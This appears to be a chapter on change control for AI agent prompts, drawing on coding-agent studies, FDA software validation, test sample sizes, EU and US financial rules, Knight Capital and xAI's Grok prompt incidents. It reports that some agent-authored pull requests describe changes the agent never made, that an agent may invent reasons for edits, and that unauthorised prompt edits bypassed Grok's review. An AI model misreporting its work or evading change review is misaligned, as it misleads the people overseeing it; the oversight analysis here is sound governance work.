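The shop can find out some of what changed in software on its own machines by intercepting the requests that the software sends. Paixão and colleagues ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, each in a fresh, isolated environment with the same user prompt, and intercepted the first request that each release sent to its main model. Anthropic keeps the source history of Claude Code private, but the intercepted requests showed that version 2.1.69 had replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding tools, which cut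 the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions a day later. The researchers could establish exactly what had changed in the request, but they could not trace why without the source history.

Version numbers would have been a poor substitute for intercepting requests, because only 29% of releases changed any instruction or tool definition from the previous release, ignoring details such as dates. But interception captured only the first request of each session, and it can't reveal changes inside the provider's model.

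### How well developers explain their changes

The best evidence on actual practice comes from public code repositories, where Tafreshipour and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the commit messages in their sample mentioned the prompt change. One reason may be that developers seldom edit a prompt on its own. Tafreshipour's team used a rough automatic classification to attribute 59.7% of the commits that changed prompts to new features, and developers who have just built a feature will naturally describe that in the commit message.

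Paixão and colleagues found a similar pattern in the four open-source agents they studied. They traced the instruction changes to 496 standalone commits and pull requests (sets of edits submitted for review). In 236 of these (48%), the developers explained why the instructions had changed. One explanation, from Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, was "Fix issue where Gemini CLI can make changes when simply asked a question". In another 208 (42%), they explained only the accompanying code change, and in 52 they gave no reason.

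The two studies are not directly comparable, so the difference between 22% and 48% should not be read as a rise. Tafreshipour's team looked only at commit messages and counted any mention of the prompt. The later study looked for reasons, and searched review discussions and linked issues as well. It also covered agents from large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

A comparison within the later study is more useful. Developers gave no reason in 38% of lone commits but in only 7% of pull requests. They may save pull requests for the changes they care about, so the procedure may not explain the difference. Still, having to explain an edit to a colleague plausibly leads to better explanations, and a company can easily adopt that practice. Developers rarely cited safety, even where it might seem most relevant. They gave a reason for 24 units that altered text about permissions or hard-to-reverse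 operations, and cited safety for two of them.

An explanation can also be wrong, so every record should include the old and new text, and readers should never rely on the explanation alone. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared commit messages with the actual edits for 277 versions of published skills that developers had modified. Skills are extensions made up mainly of written instructions. On average, the messages captured 63.4% of the types of change in the edits, and 59.8% of the types described in the messages had no match in the edits. The second figure probably overstates how often developers were wrong, because the researchers sorted changes into 46 fairly similar types and people describe edits loosely.

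Developers hardly ever mention the model either. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 6,957 commits that revised skills, found that 0.4% of the subject lines named a model version. The omission matters when someone tunes a prompt to one model and later runs it on another, as happened at the shop on 9 March. Reeve didn't have to record the model herself, because manifest number 62 identifies the one in use when she made the edit.

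None of these studies covered the internal records of ordinary companies. A company may keep its reasons for changes in tickets or meeting notes, which a study of commits would miss, or it may let staff edit prompts in a web form that has no field for a reason. Ojewale and colleagues say the relevant information in many current deployments is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. If that's right, some companies have better records of their reasons than the public data suggest, but would need a long time to assemble them after an incident.

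### How fine the record should be

A single line can change an agent's behaviour considerably. Wang and colleagues wrote requests that called for rules developers had added to real skills. Each rule named something specific, such as a command or a file. In tests where 16 models each gave a single answer, the revised skill raised compliance with the new rule by 41 percentage points on average. Four agents working in a test environment took the required action 16 to 36 percentage points more often with the revised skill.

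In a follow-up with four models, adding only the line that stated the rule produced about two thirds of the full revision's effect, while adding unrelated text as long as the revision had no detectable effect. Revisions that changed only prose or examples changed compliance with an existing rule by less than two points.

The number of changed words is therefore a bad guide to whether an edit needs a record. Tidying up can also do harm. In an exploratory part of the study, deleting a rule that duplicated another lowered compliance by 12 points, though this rests on only 27 cases. An employee who removes a repeated warning from the refund prompt would probably consider it housekeeping and, given the choice, not record it.

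It makes sense for software to save the old text, new text, time and login for every edit, even a changed comma. The employee can then write one full record for each purpose, so five edits that all serve to accept drop-off receipts can share a record. If Reeve had also softened the agent's tone that morning, that change would need its own record, because the shop might later want to undo one change and keep the other. For a spelling correction, the saved text and the word "spelling" are enough.

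The work of keeping records depends on how often people edit. *Agent READMEs* found median gaps of one to three days between edits to coding agents' instruction files, and 92 of 100 sampled edits changed the instructions themselves. At one edit every three days, spending ten minutes on each record would take less than two hours a month. But half of the 155 files in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) had never changed, and another 23% had changed once.

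### Agents that write their own records

Agents already write many of these explanations. Wang and colleagues found the signature of an AI agent or other bot on 37.6% of the commits that revised skills. The true share could well be higher, because whether an agent signs depends partly on its maker's instructions. Paixão and colleagues found an instruction to sign commits in almost all the Claude Code releases they captured. OpenCode dropped a similar instruction in August 2025, and the other three agents' captured instructions never contained one. A missing signature therefore doesn't prove that a human wrote the edit. The shop should identify the author from the login and give each agent its own login.

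Agents describe their code changes fairly reliably. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The most common problem was that the description included changes the agent hadn't made. Such errors are rare but could badly mislead an investigator, who might rule out a fault because the record lists it as fixed.

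*Lore* (2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, argues that an agent's message typically summarizes the edit without explaining the decision behind it. The paper offers no measurements, but we would expect this when a person asks for an edit without giving a reason. If Reeve had told an agent only to "accept drop-off receipts too", the agent could not have known about the late tracking or the 31 complaints. It might have supplied a plausible reason, such as making returns more convenient, and the shop would then have had no cause to restore the old line.

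An agent may reasonably draft the description of a change, with the old and new text beside it. When a person asked for the change, that person should write or confirm the reason. When the agent proposed the change, the record should name the agent as author, label the reason as the agent's own and link to the activity log of the task that prompted the change. The agent shouldn't fill in the authority field for its own change. That entry should come from the login of the person who authorized the change, or from a standing rule that a named person signed.

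## Testing after a change: software validation in medical devices

Dana Reeve tried her new refund line on five old cases, and the agent got all five right. An insulin pump maker would need much better evidence before changing its pumps' software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, expects makers to validate their software before release and to re-establish that validation after every change.

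Validation means documented evidence that software meets its users' needs and intended use. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) distinguishes it from verification, which checks the output of each development stage against that stage's requirements. In the FDA training slides *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, Tartal sums up verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device".

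Reeve's edit could easily pass verification and fail validation. If the agent now pays whenever a customer shows a drop-off receipt, it does exactly what she wrote. But the shop needs refunds to go to people who returned their goods, and a receipt may be poor evidence of that.

### From a proposed change to a release

Suppose a company makes a drug pump on which nurses set the rate in millilitres per hour, and it wants to let them enter millilitres per minute as well.

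Developers first work out what the change could affect. The FDA warns that a small local change can have a large effect elsewhere, so this analysis has to cover the whole system. The pump's developers would trace every part that uses the rate, such as the display, the high-dose alarm and the log of drug given. They work from design documents, and good documents let them rule out more parts and retest less. They also update the specification before changing the code.

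Then they test the change itself. Every test needs an expected result, written down beforehand, or nobody can judge the actual result objectively. Here, an entry of 2 ml per minute should deliver 120 ml in an hour.

The developers then do regression testing, which means rerunning tests the software previously passed and comparing the new results with the old ones to catch unintended effects. They would retest the alarm and the log even though nobody edited either. Regression testing is only possible if the company kept its old tests and results, and the FDA notes that revalidation can cost far more if it didn't.

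The amount of testing needed depends on the software's complexity and the harm it could do. The FDA explicitly says a firm's size is no reason to do less. A new dose calculation needs many tests, preferably run by people who didn't write it, while a reworded help screen may need very few. After testing, the company records the results, deals with any faults it found and updates every document the change has made out of date.

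The 2002 document is guidance, which companies don't have to follow if they can comply with the law in another way. The binding requirement is in the FDA's quality-system rule, which since 2 February 2026 has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. Tartal explains that before putting a design change into effect, a maker must determine how significant it is, then review it, verify or validate it as appropriate, and approve it. The maker must also keep records of the change in the device's design file. A large change may also need a new FDA review, unless the agency has authorised it in advance.

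Under the new rule, inspectors can also read a manufacturer's internal audits and its audits of suppliers, which the old rule exempted, according to the FDA's FAQ page *Quality Management System Regulation*.

Device makers also use IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2006), a standard written specifically for software. It covers maintenance, change control, the risks that changes bring and the handling of reported problems. It doesn't cover validation or the final release of the device, so a company that follows it closely must still show that the pump meets its users' needs.

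IEC 62304 sorts software into safety classes, from A, roughly where a failure would not injure anyone, to C, where it could kill. OpenRegulatory's *SOP Change Management*, a template for device companies, lists 13 of the standard's clauses that bear on changes. Eleven apply to every class, and the other two, both about the risks of a change, apply only to B and C. Makers of class A software can therefore skip some of the risk analysis, but they must still follow nearly all the listed clauses.

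The standard is also old, dating from 2006 with an amendment in 2015. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, reported in July 2026 that the committee revising it had received nearly 1,500 comments on its latest draft. The institute thinks the second edition may not appear until 2029. The current text stays in force until then.

### Software in the device and software that makes it

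A pump company also runs software that never goes into a pump, for example to control factory machines or track complaints. It has to validate this software too, but the FDA has made that easier.

Under the 2002 guidance, the company was supposed to follow a written protocol, with documented test cases, criteria and results. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), an update of a version issued in September 2025, has replaced that part of the guidance. A company now identifies the purpose of each software function, then determines whether a failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that makes the device unsafe. If it could, the function has a "high process risk" and the company should test it more rigorously.

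Two of the FDA's examples differ only in whether a person checks the materials. In the first, software orders materials and sends them to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. The company rates this as an intermediate risk because the person should reject any wrong material. In the second, the software also does the checking, and the risk is high.

For functions that are not high-risk, the FDA suggests unscripted testing, in which a tester works without written steps, exploring the software or guessing where it might fail. A company can also rely on its supplier's tests and on monitoring after installation. It can keep the software's logs as evidence instead of printing documents and taking screenshots.

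The FDA provides a sample record for a spreadsheet that graphs manufacturing faults. The record lists the spreadsheet's purpose and version, the risk, what the tester tried, the result, the tester's name and the date. The tester found one error, which appeared when someone typed text into a field meant for numbers, and the record describes the fix.

The relaxation is limited because the older guidance already allowed less testing where there was less risk, and the law still requires validation. The main change is in what counts as adequate evidence. The FDA lists AI tools among the software this approach can cover, but only those used in production or quality management. The approach doesn't cover an AI system that is itself a medical device.

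A refund agent is more like factory software than like a pump, since its mistakes mostly cost money. The restocking examples apply almost unchanged, so an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to check needs less testing than one that pays them itself. This holds only if the clerk does check them, and a clerk who has approved many good refunds in a row may not check the next one carefully.

Reeve's unscripted trial would be acceptable in form, because her record has a version, a tester, a date and a result. But it has no assessment of what could go wrong if the new line were a mistake, and she needed that to judge whether five cases were enough.

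### The recall figures

The FDA supports its advice on software changes with an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. The agency attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. Of those, 192 (79%) came from defects introduced when makers changed the software after its first production and distribution.

The 192 recalls don't show how risky a change was, because the FDA doesn't say how many changes makers released. If there were 1,000, about one in five led to a recall. If there were 20,000, it was about one in a hundred. Software also spends most of its life after its first release, so there is plenty of time for later changes to introduce faults.

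The figure also isn't evidence that testing works, because the FDA didn't compare makers who retested thoroughly with makers who didn't. The FDA doesn't report how many of the 192 changes had passed a regression test, so some of these recalls may well have happened despite careful validation.

The 79% also depends on how one classifies defects. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn studied software recalls from 1983 to 1997, a period that overlaps with the FDA's. They sorted the 342 faults they had enough information to classify by the kind of mistake, and put only 6% under "change impact". They filed a faulty change to a counting routine, for instance, under "calculation". The FDA classified defects by when they were introduced, so both figures could be right.

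The examples of change faults suggest why regression tests are useful. Some devices lost working functions over several upgrades, and others went back to a defect from at least two versions earlier. Rerunning old tests is a good way to find both problems.

Newer data don't settle what share of software recalls are caused by changes. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues analysed 43,100 recalls of devices that had reached the US market because they resembled existing ones. Software was the root cause of 3,715 (9%). Of these, 283 were coded as a design change or a failure of change control. Another 3,103 were coded as "software design", which could mean a fault in the original version or one introduced by an update. The share due to changes could therefore be as low as 8%, or as high as 91%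 if all the "software design" faults came from updates.

The share of AI-enabled device recalls due to software is uncertain. Chen and colleagues attribute 75 of 162 recalls (46%) to software, while *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 (75%).

Only one of these studies relates recalls to the number of changes. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that an average of one more approved modification a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. It counted all kinds of modifications, not just software changes. Complicated devices may both change more and fail more, and manufacturers modify faulty devices to fix them, so the modifications themselves probably didn't cause all of the increase.

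I would not put much weight on the recall data as evidence for compulsory testing, though they make it plausible that changes are a major source of faults. The better argument is that a person who edits one part of a system can't foresee everything that depends on it, and rerunning old tests is a direct way to check whether the edit broke any of it.

### A specification made of prose

That argument applies to agents too, but the method was designed for software with a precise specification. The FDA wants requirements detailed enough to measure or objectively check, such as "deliver 120 ml in an hour". The refund agent's requirements are in its system prompt, and "the customer shows a drop-off receipt" leaves many cases undecided, such as a blurred photo or a receipt with no order number.

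The prompt also can't be the standard for its own test, because checking the agent against the new prompt shows only whether it obeys the new line, not whether the line was a good idea.

The shop can get around this by writing its expected results separately. Before the test, someone who knows the returns policy takes a few hundred cases and decides whether the agent should pay each one, refuse it or pass it to a person, and these answers become the specification. Writing them may be tedious, but it will expose gaps in the policy, such as how to handle the blurred photo, that an employee would otherwise discover from a complaint. The agent can word its replies in many acceptable ways, so the answers should mostly cover what it does.

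Impact analysis is harder to apply to agents. The pump's developers can trace which parts of the code use the rate and retest only those. An agent's model receives the whole prompt at once, and developers can't establish on paper that a line about receipts won't affect how the agent handles exchanges. A regression test for a prompt edit should therefore cover all of the agent's tasks, including those that seem unrelated to the edit.

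The shop also has to test a model that it can't inspect. Device makers have the same problem with bought software, and the FDA still holds them responsible for it. If the supplier won't share its validation evidence, the maker has to test the software from the outside. The FDA cautions that outside testing isn't enough for many uses, and that the software may then be unsuitable. The refund shop can only test from the outside, but if it calls a fixed model version instead of an alias, it can test a new version before switching to it.

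Variation in the agent's output also complicates regression testing. A regression test compares a new result with an old one, but an unchanged agent may pay a refund on one run and refuse the same refund on the next. Either a difference or a match between the two results may therefore be due to chance. The FDA's definition of validation requires that software can fulfil its requirements "consistently", so the test has to measure how often the agent gets a case right.

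Medical software testers already use statistical testing, in which they generate large numbers of random inputs that match how people are expected to use the software, or how they might misuse it. The FDA regards this method as an addition to ordinary tests and says that it needs a stable product. An agent does not meet that condition if its model can change partway through the test.

### How many runs a test needs

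If an agent fails in a fraction p of cases and its runs are independent, the chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

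After 300 clean runs, the shop can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%. The shortcut is inaccurate for five runs, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%, so Reeve's test was compatible with an agent that got nearly half its refunds wrong.

This calculation suits failures that should never happen, such as paying twice for the same order, but testing alone gives weak assurance against them. The shop handles 36,500 cases a year, so a failure rate just under 0.1% could still mean about 36 double payments a year. It would be better for the refund tool to reject any second payment for an order. That rule is ordinary code with a precise specification, so the pump company's methods work on it unchanged.

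Clean runs are the wrong standard for ordinary mistakes, though, because the old agent already got 1% of refunds wrong. An equally good agent would have about a 95% chance of failing a test that required 300 clean runs. The shop needs to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, which takes many more runs.

The usual formula for the number of runs of each version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

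where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. One is a 5% significance level, meaning that if the versions are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The other is 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. For error rates of 1% and 2%, the brackets come to 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001. So n is about 2,300 for each version, or 4,600 runs in all.

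At 100 cases a day, 2,300 cases is more than three weeks of business. The shop can reduce the number somewhat:

- If it only wants to know whether the new version is worse, and doesn't care whether it is better, about 1,800 runs of each version will do.
- If it gives both versions the same cases, it can concentrate on the cases where they disagree. In the best case, where the new version repeats all of the old one's mistakes and adds as many again, about 800 cases are enough.

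Repeating a small set of cases helps much less. A hundred cases run 23 times each makes 2,300 runs, but an agent that fails a case once will probably fail it again. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same case, those 2,300 runs provide about as much information as 190 independent ones.

### How much a small edit can do

These numbers depend heavily on the size of the effect, and the effects of prompt edits vary widely. Wang and colleagues measured a 41-point rise in compliance when a revised skill added a rule, and a 12-point fall after a duplicate rule was deleted. A single prompt line lowered the performance of Anthropic's coding agent by 3% on one evaluation.

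The table applies the formula to effects of these sizes. The starting rates are assumptions, and it treats Anthropic's 3% as three percentage points.

| Effect of the edit | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| Compliance with a new rule rises from 30% to 71% | 20 |
| Compliance with an old rule falls from 80% to 68% | 210 |
| Score on a broad test falls from 80% to 77% | 2,900 |
| Wrong refunds rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
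| Wrong refunds rise from 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 |

An employee can confirm in an afternoon that a prompt edit does what she intended. Unintended effects tend to be smaller, and finding them can take a hundred times as many runs. People who try out an edit by hand are probably satisfied with it because they have tested only the intended effect, which is easier to test.

Not every edit is dangerous. In Wang and colleagues' tests, revising only prose or examples had effects of less than two points, though two points is large compared with a 1% error rate. The tests also measured whether models followed particular rules, not how often an agent made costly mistakes in ordinary work, so they are only a rough guide to the refund shop's risk.

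The last row of the table shows a problem for any company that edits often. Five edits that each add 0.2 percentage points would raise wrong refunds from 1% to 2%, and no test of practical size would catch any of them individually. The shop can compare each new version with a fixed older one, such as version 14 of the prompt, as well as with its immediate predecessor. The comparison with the older version would then measure the combined increase, which 2,300 runs can detect.

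Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that edits its prompt every three days makes about 120 edits a year. With tests at the 5% level, about three harmless edits will look harmful by chance, so the team should repeat a test that gives a bad result before abandoning the edit.

### Automated tests and the cases they miss

A pump company that had to run 4,600 tests by hand for each small edit would make few edits, but an agent's tests can run automatically, many at a time, and overnight. If one run costs 5p, a full comparison costs £230. Suppose the average wrong refund is £38 and a doubled error rate means one extra wrong refund a day. That would cost the shop nearly £14,000 a year, so the test pays for itself if it catches the doubling a week sooner.

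Marking the results can take more work than producing them. When the right decision is already on file, software can compare it with what the agent did. If a person has to read each run for two minutes, 4,600 runs will take about 150 hours. A second model could do the marking instead, but its mistakes would obscure the agent's. Suppose it catches every wrong refund but also marks 2% of the correct ones as wrong. The shop would then have to distinguish measured error rates of 3% and 4%, which takes about 5,500 runs per version. The FDA asks that testing tools be at least as good as the software they help to develop, and a model that marks refunds should meet that standard too.

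The more serious limitation is that a test suite contains only cases that somebody thought of or that have already happened. The FDA warns that a test that finds no errors may have been superficial. At the refund shop, a drop-off receipt made no difference under the old prompt, so few customers would have sent one. Even a perfect replay of 2,300 cases from February would therefore barely test the line that Reeve added.

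Past cases can't show how customers will respond to the change either. Once people learn that a receipt is enough, a few may post an empty box, photograph the receipt and ask for a refund. And if the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, the records won't contain the customer's answer.

The shop can write some of these cases itself. The FDA recommends unscripted testing for factory software, and just an hour of it, with an employee playing a dishonest customer, might well have turned up the empty box. Such testing could find a fault that thousands of replayed cases would miss. But the employee can try only what they can imagine, and the testing gives no estimate of how often real customers will try the same things.

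To measure that, the shop has to try the new prompt on real customers, perhaps by giving half of them the new version and the rest the old one. At 50 cases a day for each version, collecting 2,300 of each would take 46 days. If the new version is twice as bad, the trial would cause about 23 extra wrong refunds, costing about £874. A shop might reasonably accept that. Such a trial would be much harder to justify for an agent that gives medical advice, where the maker would want stricter tests before release and a person checking the agent's decisions during the trial.

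## Who must approve a change: practice in finance

Only Dana Reeve read the new refund line before it went live. That may be a tolerable risk for a small shop, but a bank in the European Union would probably have broken the law by doing the same, because EU rules require someone independent of the author to approve changes to a financial firm's systems.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the principle that no one should be able to carry out a risky action alone. Accountants applied it to money long before anyone applied it to software. For example, the clerk who prepares a payment may not also sign it off. In software, the author of a change may not approve or install it alone. A second person may notice a mistake, and the rule also means that a dishonest employee has to find an accomplice.

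Typically, a developer at a bank writes a change and files a request, a reviewer approves or rejects it, and an operations team or a release program installs it. The installation step matters most, because developers who can write directly to the live system can skip approval.

Reeve saved version 15 of the prompt and put it live herself. The shop could separate those steps without hiring anyone. Saving an edit would create only a draft, and only a release program could write to the live prompt. Once a different person had approved the draft, the program would check that its hash still matched the hash on the approval before publishing it. Without that check, an author could get a harmless draft approved and then add a line. The two logins would also have to be controlled by different people. If Reeve can tell an AI agent to approve her draft, the agent's separate login adds no protection.

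Large firms often send their riskier changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who approve or reject them and schedule them to avoid conflicts. Routine changes usually don't need individual review because the board has approved that type of change in advance. The standing permission that Reeve's manager gave in January worked the same way, but it was far too broad because "rewording" covers both correcting a typo and changing who gets a refund.

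Some changes can't wait for approval. If the agent starts paying refunds twice at two in the morning, the employee on call should fix it immediately and explain the change afterwards. Someone else then reviews the change and decides whether to keep it. People in a hurry may label ordinary changes as emergencies. One way to limit this is to let anyone on call take powers away from the agent, for example by switching off its refund tool, but require advance approval for any change that gives it more. Switching off the tool will annoy customers who are owed money, but a delayed refund is easier to correct than a mistaken payment.

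### Whether the rules reach a prompt

Lawmakers wrote most of the financial rules on software changes before anyone used agents. Whether those rules cover a prompt edit depends on how broadly they describe the systems they apply to.

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. The section doesn't mention software, but auditors still look at change control, because proof that a program calculated revenue correctly in March doesn't show that it did so in April if someone could have altered it in between. They commonly look for evidence that someone other than the developer approved each change.

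By that logic, the Act applies to a prompt edit if the edit could materially affect the accounts. Edits to a listed retailer's refund agent might be covered, since refunds reduce revenue, but edits to an agent that tells customers the opening hours would not be.

Regulation SCI, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2014, applies to stock exchanges, clearing agencies and certain other market institutions, but not to most brokers. The institutions it covers must have written policies for the systems that directly support functions such as trading, order routing and market surveillance, and must keep their development and testing methods up to date. They must also send the SEC quarterly reports on material changes, using their own reasonable criteria for what is material. The regulation doesn't specify who must approve a change. Its definition of a system is broad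 enough to include an agent that looks for market abuse, along with the agent's prompt, but an exchange could well decide that rewording one line of the prompt isn't a material change.

The EU rules are much more specific about approval. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, applies to banks, insurers and many other financial firms. Its *Article 9.4(e)*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires them to ensure that all changes to their information and communication technology (ICT) systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner".

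Article 17 of a later European Union regulation, which fills in the details, requires firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of the functions that request and implement them. The word "functions" suggests that approval by a second person is not enough, since that person may belong to the same function. Firms must also document the purpose, scope, timetable and expected outcome of a change, and plan how to abort or reverse it. Reeve's record has nearly all of this, but lacks the independent approval. In an emergency, a firm may approve a change after making it.

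Article 17 applies to "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters". This seems to cover prompt edits, because an agent that starts paying refunds on weaker proof is a changed system, whatever type of file was edited. Giving the agent's login wider access is an even clearer case, because access rights are security parameters on any ordinary reading. Since the article doesn't name prompts, a bank would have some basis for arguing that a prompt is just text that software reads, much as CrowdStrike distinguished its content files from code, but the argument seems weak.

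The same regulation requires firms to test and approve ICT systems before use and after maintenance. This applies, in proportion to the risk, even to systems that people outside the ICT function develop or manage. A bank would therefore still have to test and approve the agent if its customer support staff ran it.

American banks have less guidance to follow. Their main document on models used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

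The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't cover a prompt edit to an agent. Many agents would also fall outside its definition of a model, which covers complex methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A refund agent, for example, mostly produces text and tool calls. The regulators still expect banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance excludes. Protiviti, a consultancy, reports that the regulators have also committed to a public request for information on AI models.

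The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Two of its ideas would suit agents well. The first is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. The Federal Reserve adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. The EU, by contrast, insists on independent functions. The second is that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before anyone has validated it, if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely in the meantime.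 The shop could have done something similar by capping refunds on drop-off receipts at £20 until it had finished testing.

Other financial regulators have addressed agents more directly:

- FINRA, which oversees US brokers, discussed agents in its annual oversight report in December 2025. It warned that an agent might act without a person validating or approving the action, and suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop. That is approval of what an agent does, which is a separate matter from approval of changes to the agent.
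- The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would cover agents as well as generative AI, and include change management among the expected controls.
- The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules specifically for AI. It relies on existing ones, including those that make named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm.

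### Knight Capital's eighth server

The best-known failure of change control in finance happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012 Knight added code to the program for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

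On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one, so the flag would still switch on Power Peg there. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to.

The scheme began on 1 August. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without counting how many had gone through. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

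In one attempt at a repair, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because orders were still arriving with the flag set and those servers started running Power Peg too.

The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. The SEC had the benefit of hindsight, but its conclusion is convincing because anyone who compared the eight servers would have seen that one was different. The case is weaker evidence for requiring approval before deployment, because a board that reviewed the new code in July would have seen code that later worked properly on seven servers. Knight needed a check of what was actually running, which a program could have done by comparing the hashes of the files on each server.

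Other controls might also have limited the damage. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop new orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem but didn't display the limits they were supposed to enforce. Staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

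An earlier mistake had given Knight a chance to find these gaps. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market reopened, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

Agents can fail the way the eighth server did. If the refund agent runs on several machines and one keeps the old prompt, some customers will get a different policy from the rest, and a manifest number stored with each case would show which ones. An attempt to repair an agent can also fail, as the repair did in that case. If the shop had responded to the wrong refunds on 12 March by restoring version 14 of the prompt, the old wording would have run with the new model and the new extension, a combination nobody had tried.

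### Grok's prompt and xAI's promises

According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Whereas Knight's technician had forgotten a server, xAI said that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". It didn't name the person, publish the edit or explain how the person bypassed the review.

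The May change was the second such episode in three months. In February, users noticed a new line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) quoted xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who blamed an employee for making the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed it after users complained. The company therefore knew by February that one person could alter what Grok told the public, and in May someone without authority altered it again.

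After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could review every change. It also said it would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The next failure came less than two months later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally added old, deprecated instructions. Grok produced antisemitic posts, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, one of which was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". Deprecated instructions also took effect again at Knight, for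 much the same reason: nobody had deleted them.

None of the three remedies worked that night. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that some of the wording xAI blamed never appeared in the history of its published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested publishing them automatically whenever a new one went live. The monitoring team, if it was in place by then, didn't prevent 16 hours of exposure, although xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately.

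It is harder to judge whether xAI kept its promise of review, because it didn't disclose who had reviewed the update. A code change introduced the instructions, so if the new checks covered only prompt files, the update would have bypassed them without anyone breaking a rule. A company can prevent this by having its release program assemble the full text the model will receive, compare it with the last approved text and stop the release if they differ.

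Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported another change from the same week, in which xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The company appears to have made this decision itself. Separation of duties protects a company from an individual acting alone, but no approval rule helps outsiders who dislike what the company has decided. They have to rely on publication instead.

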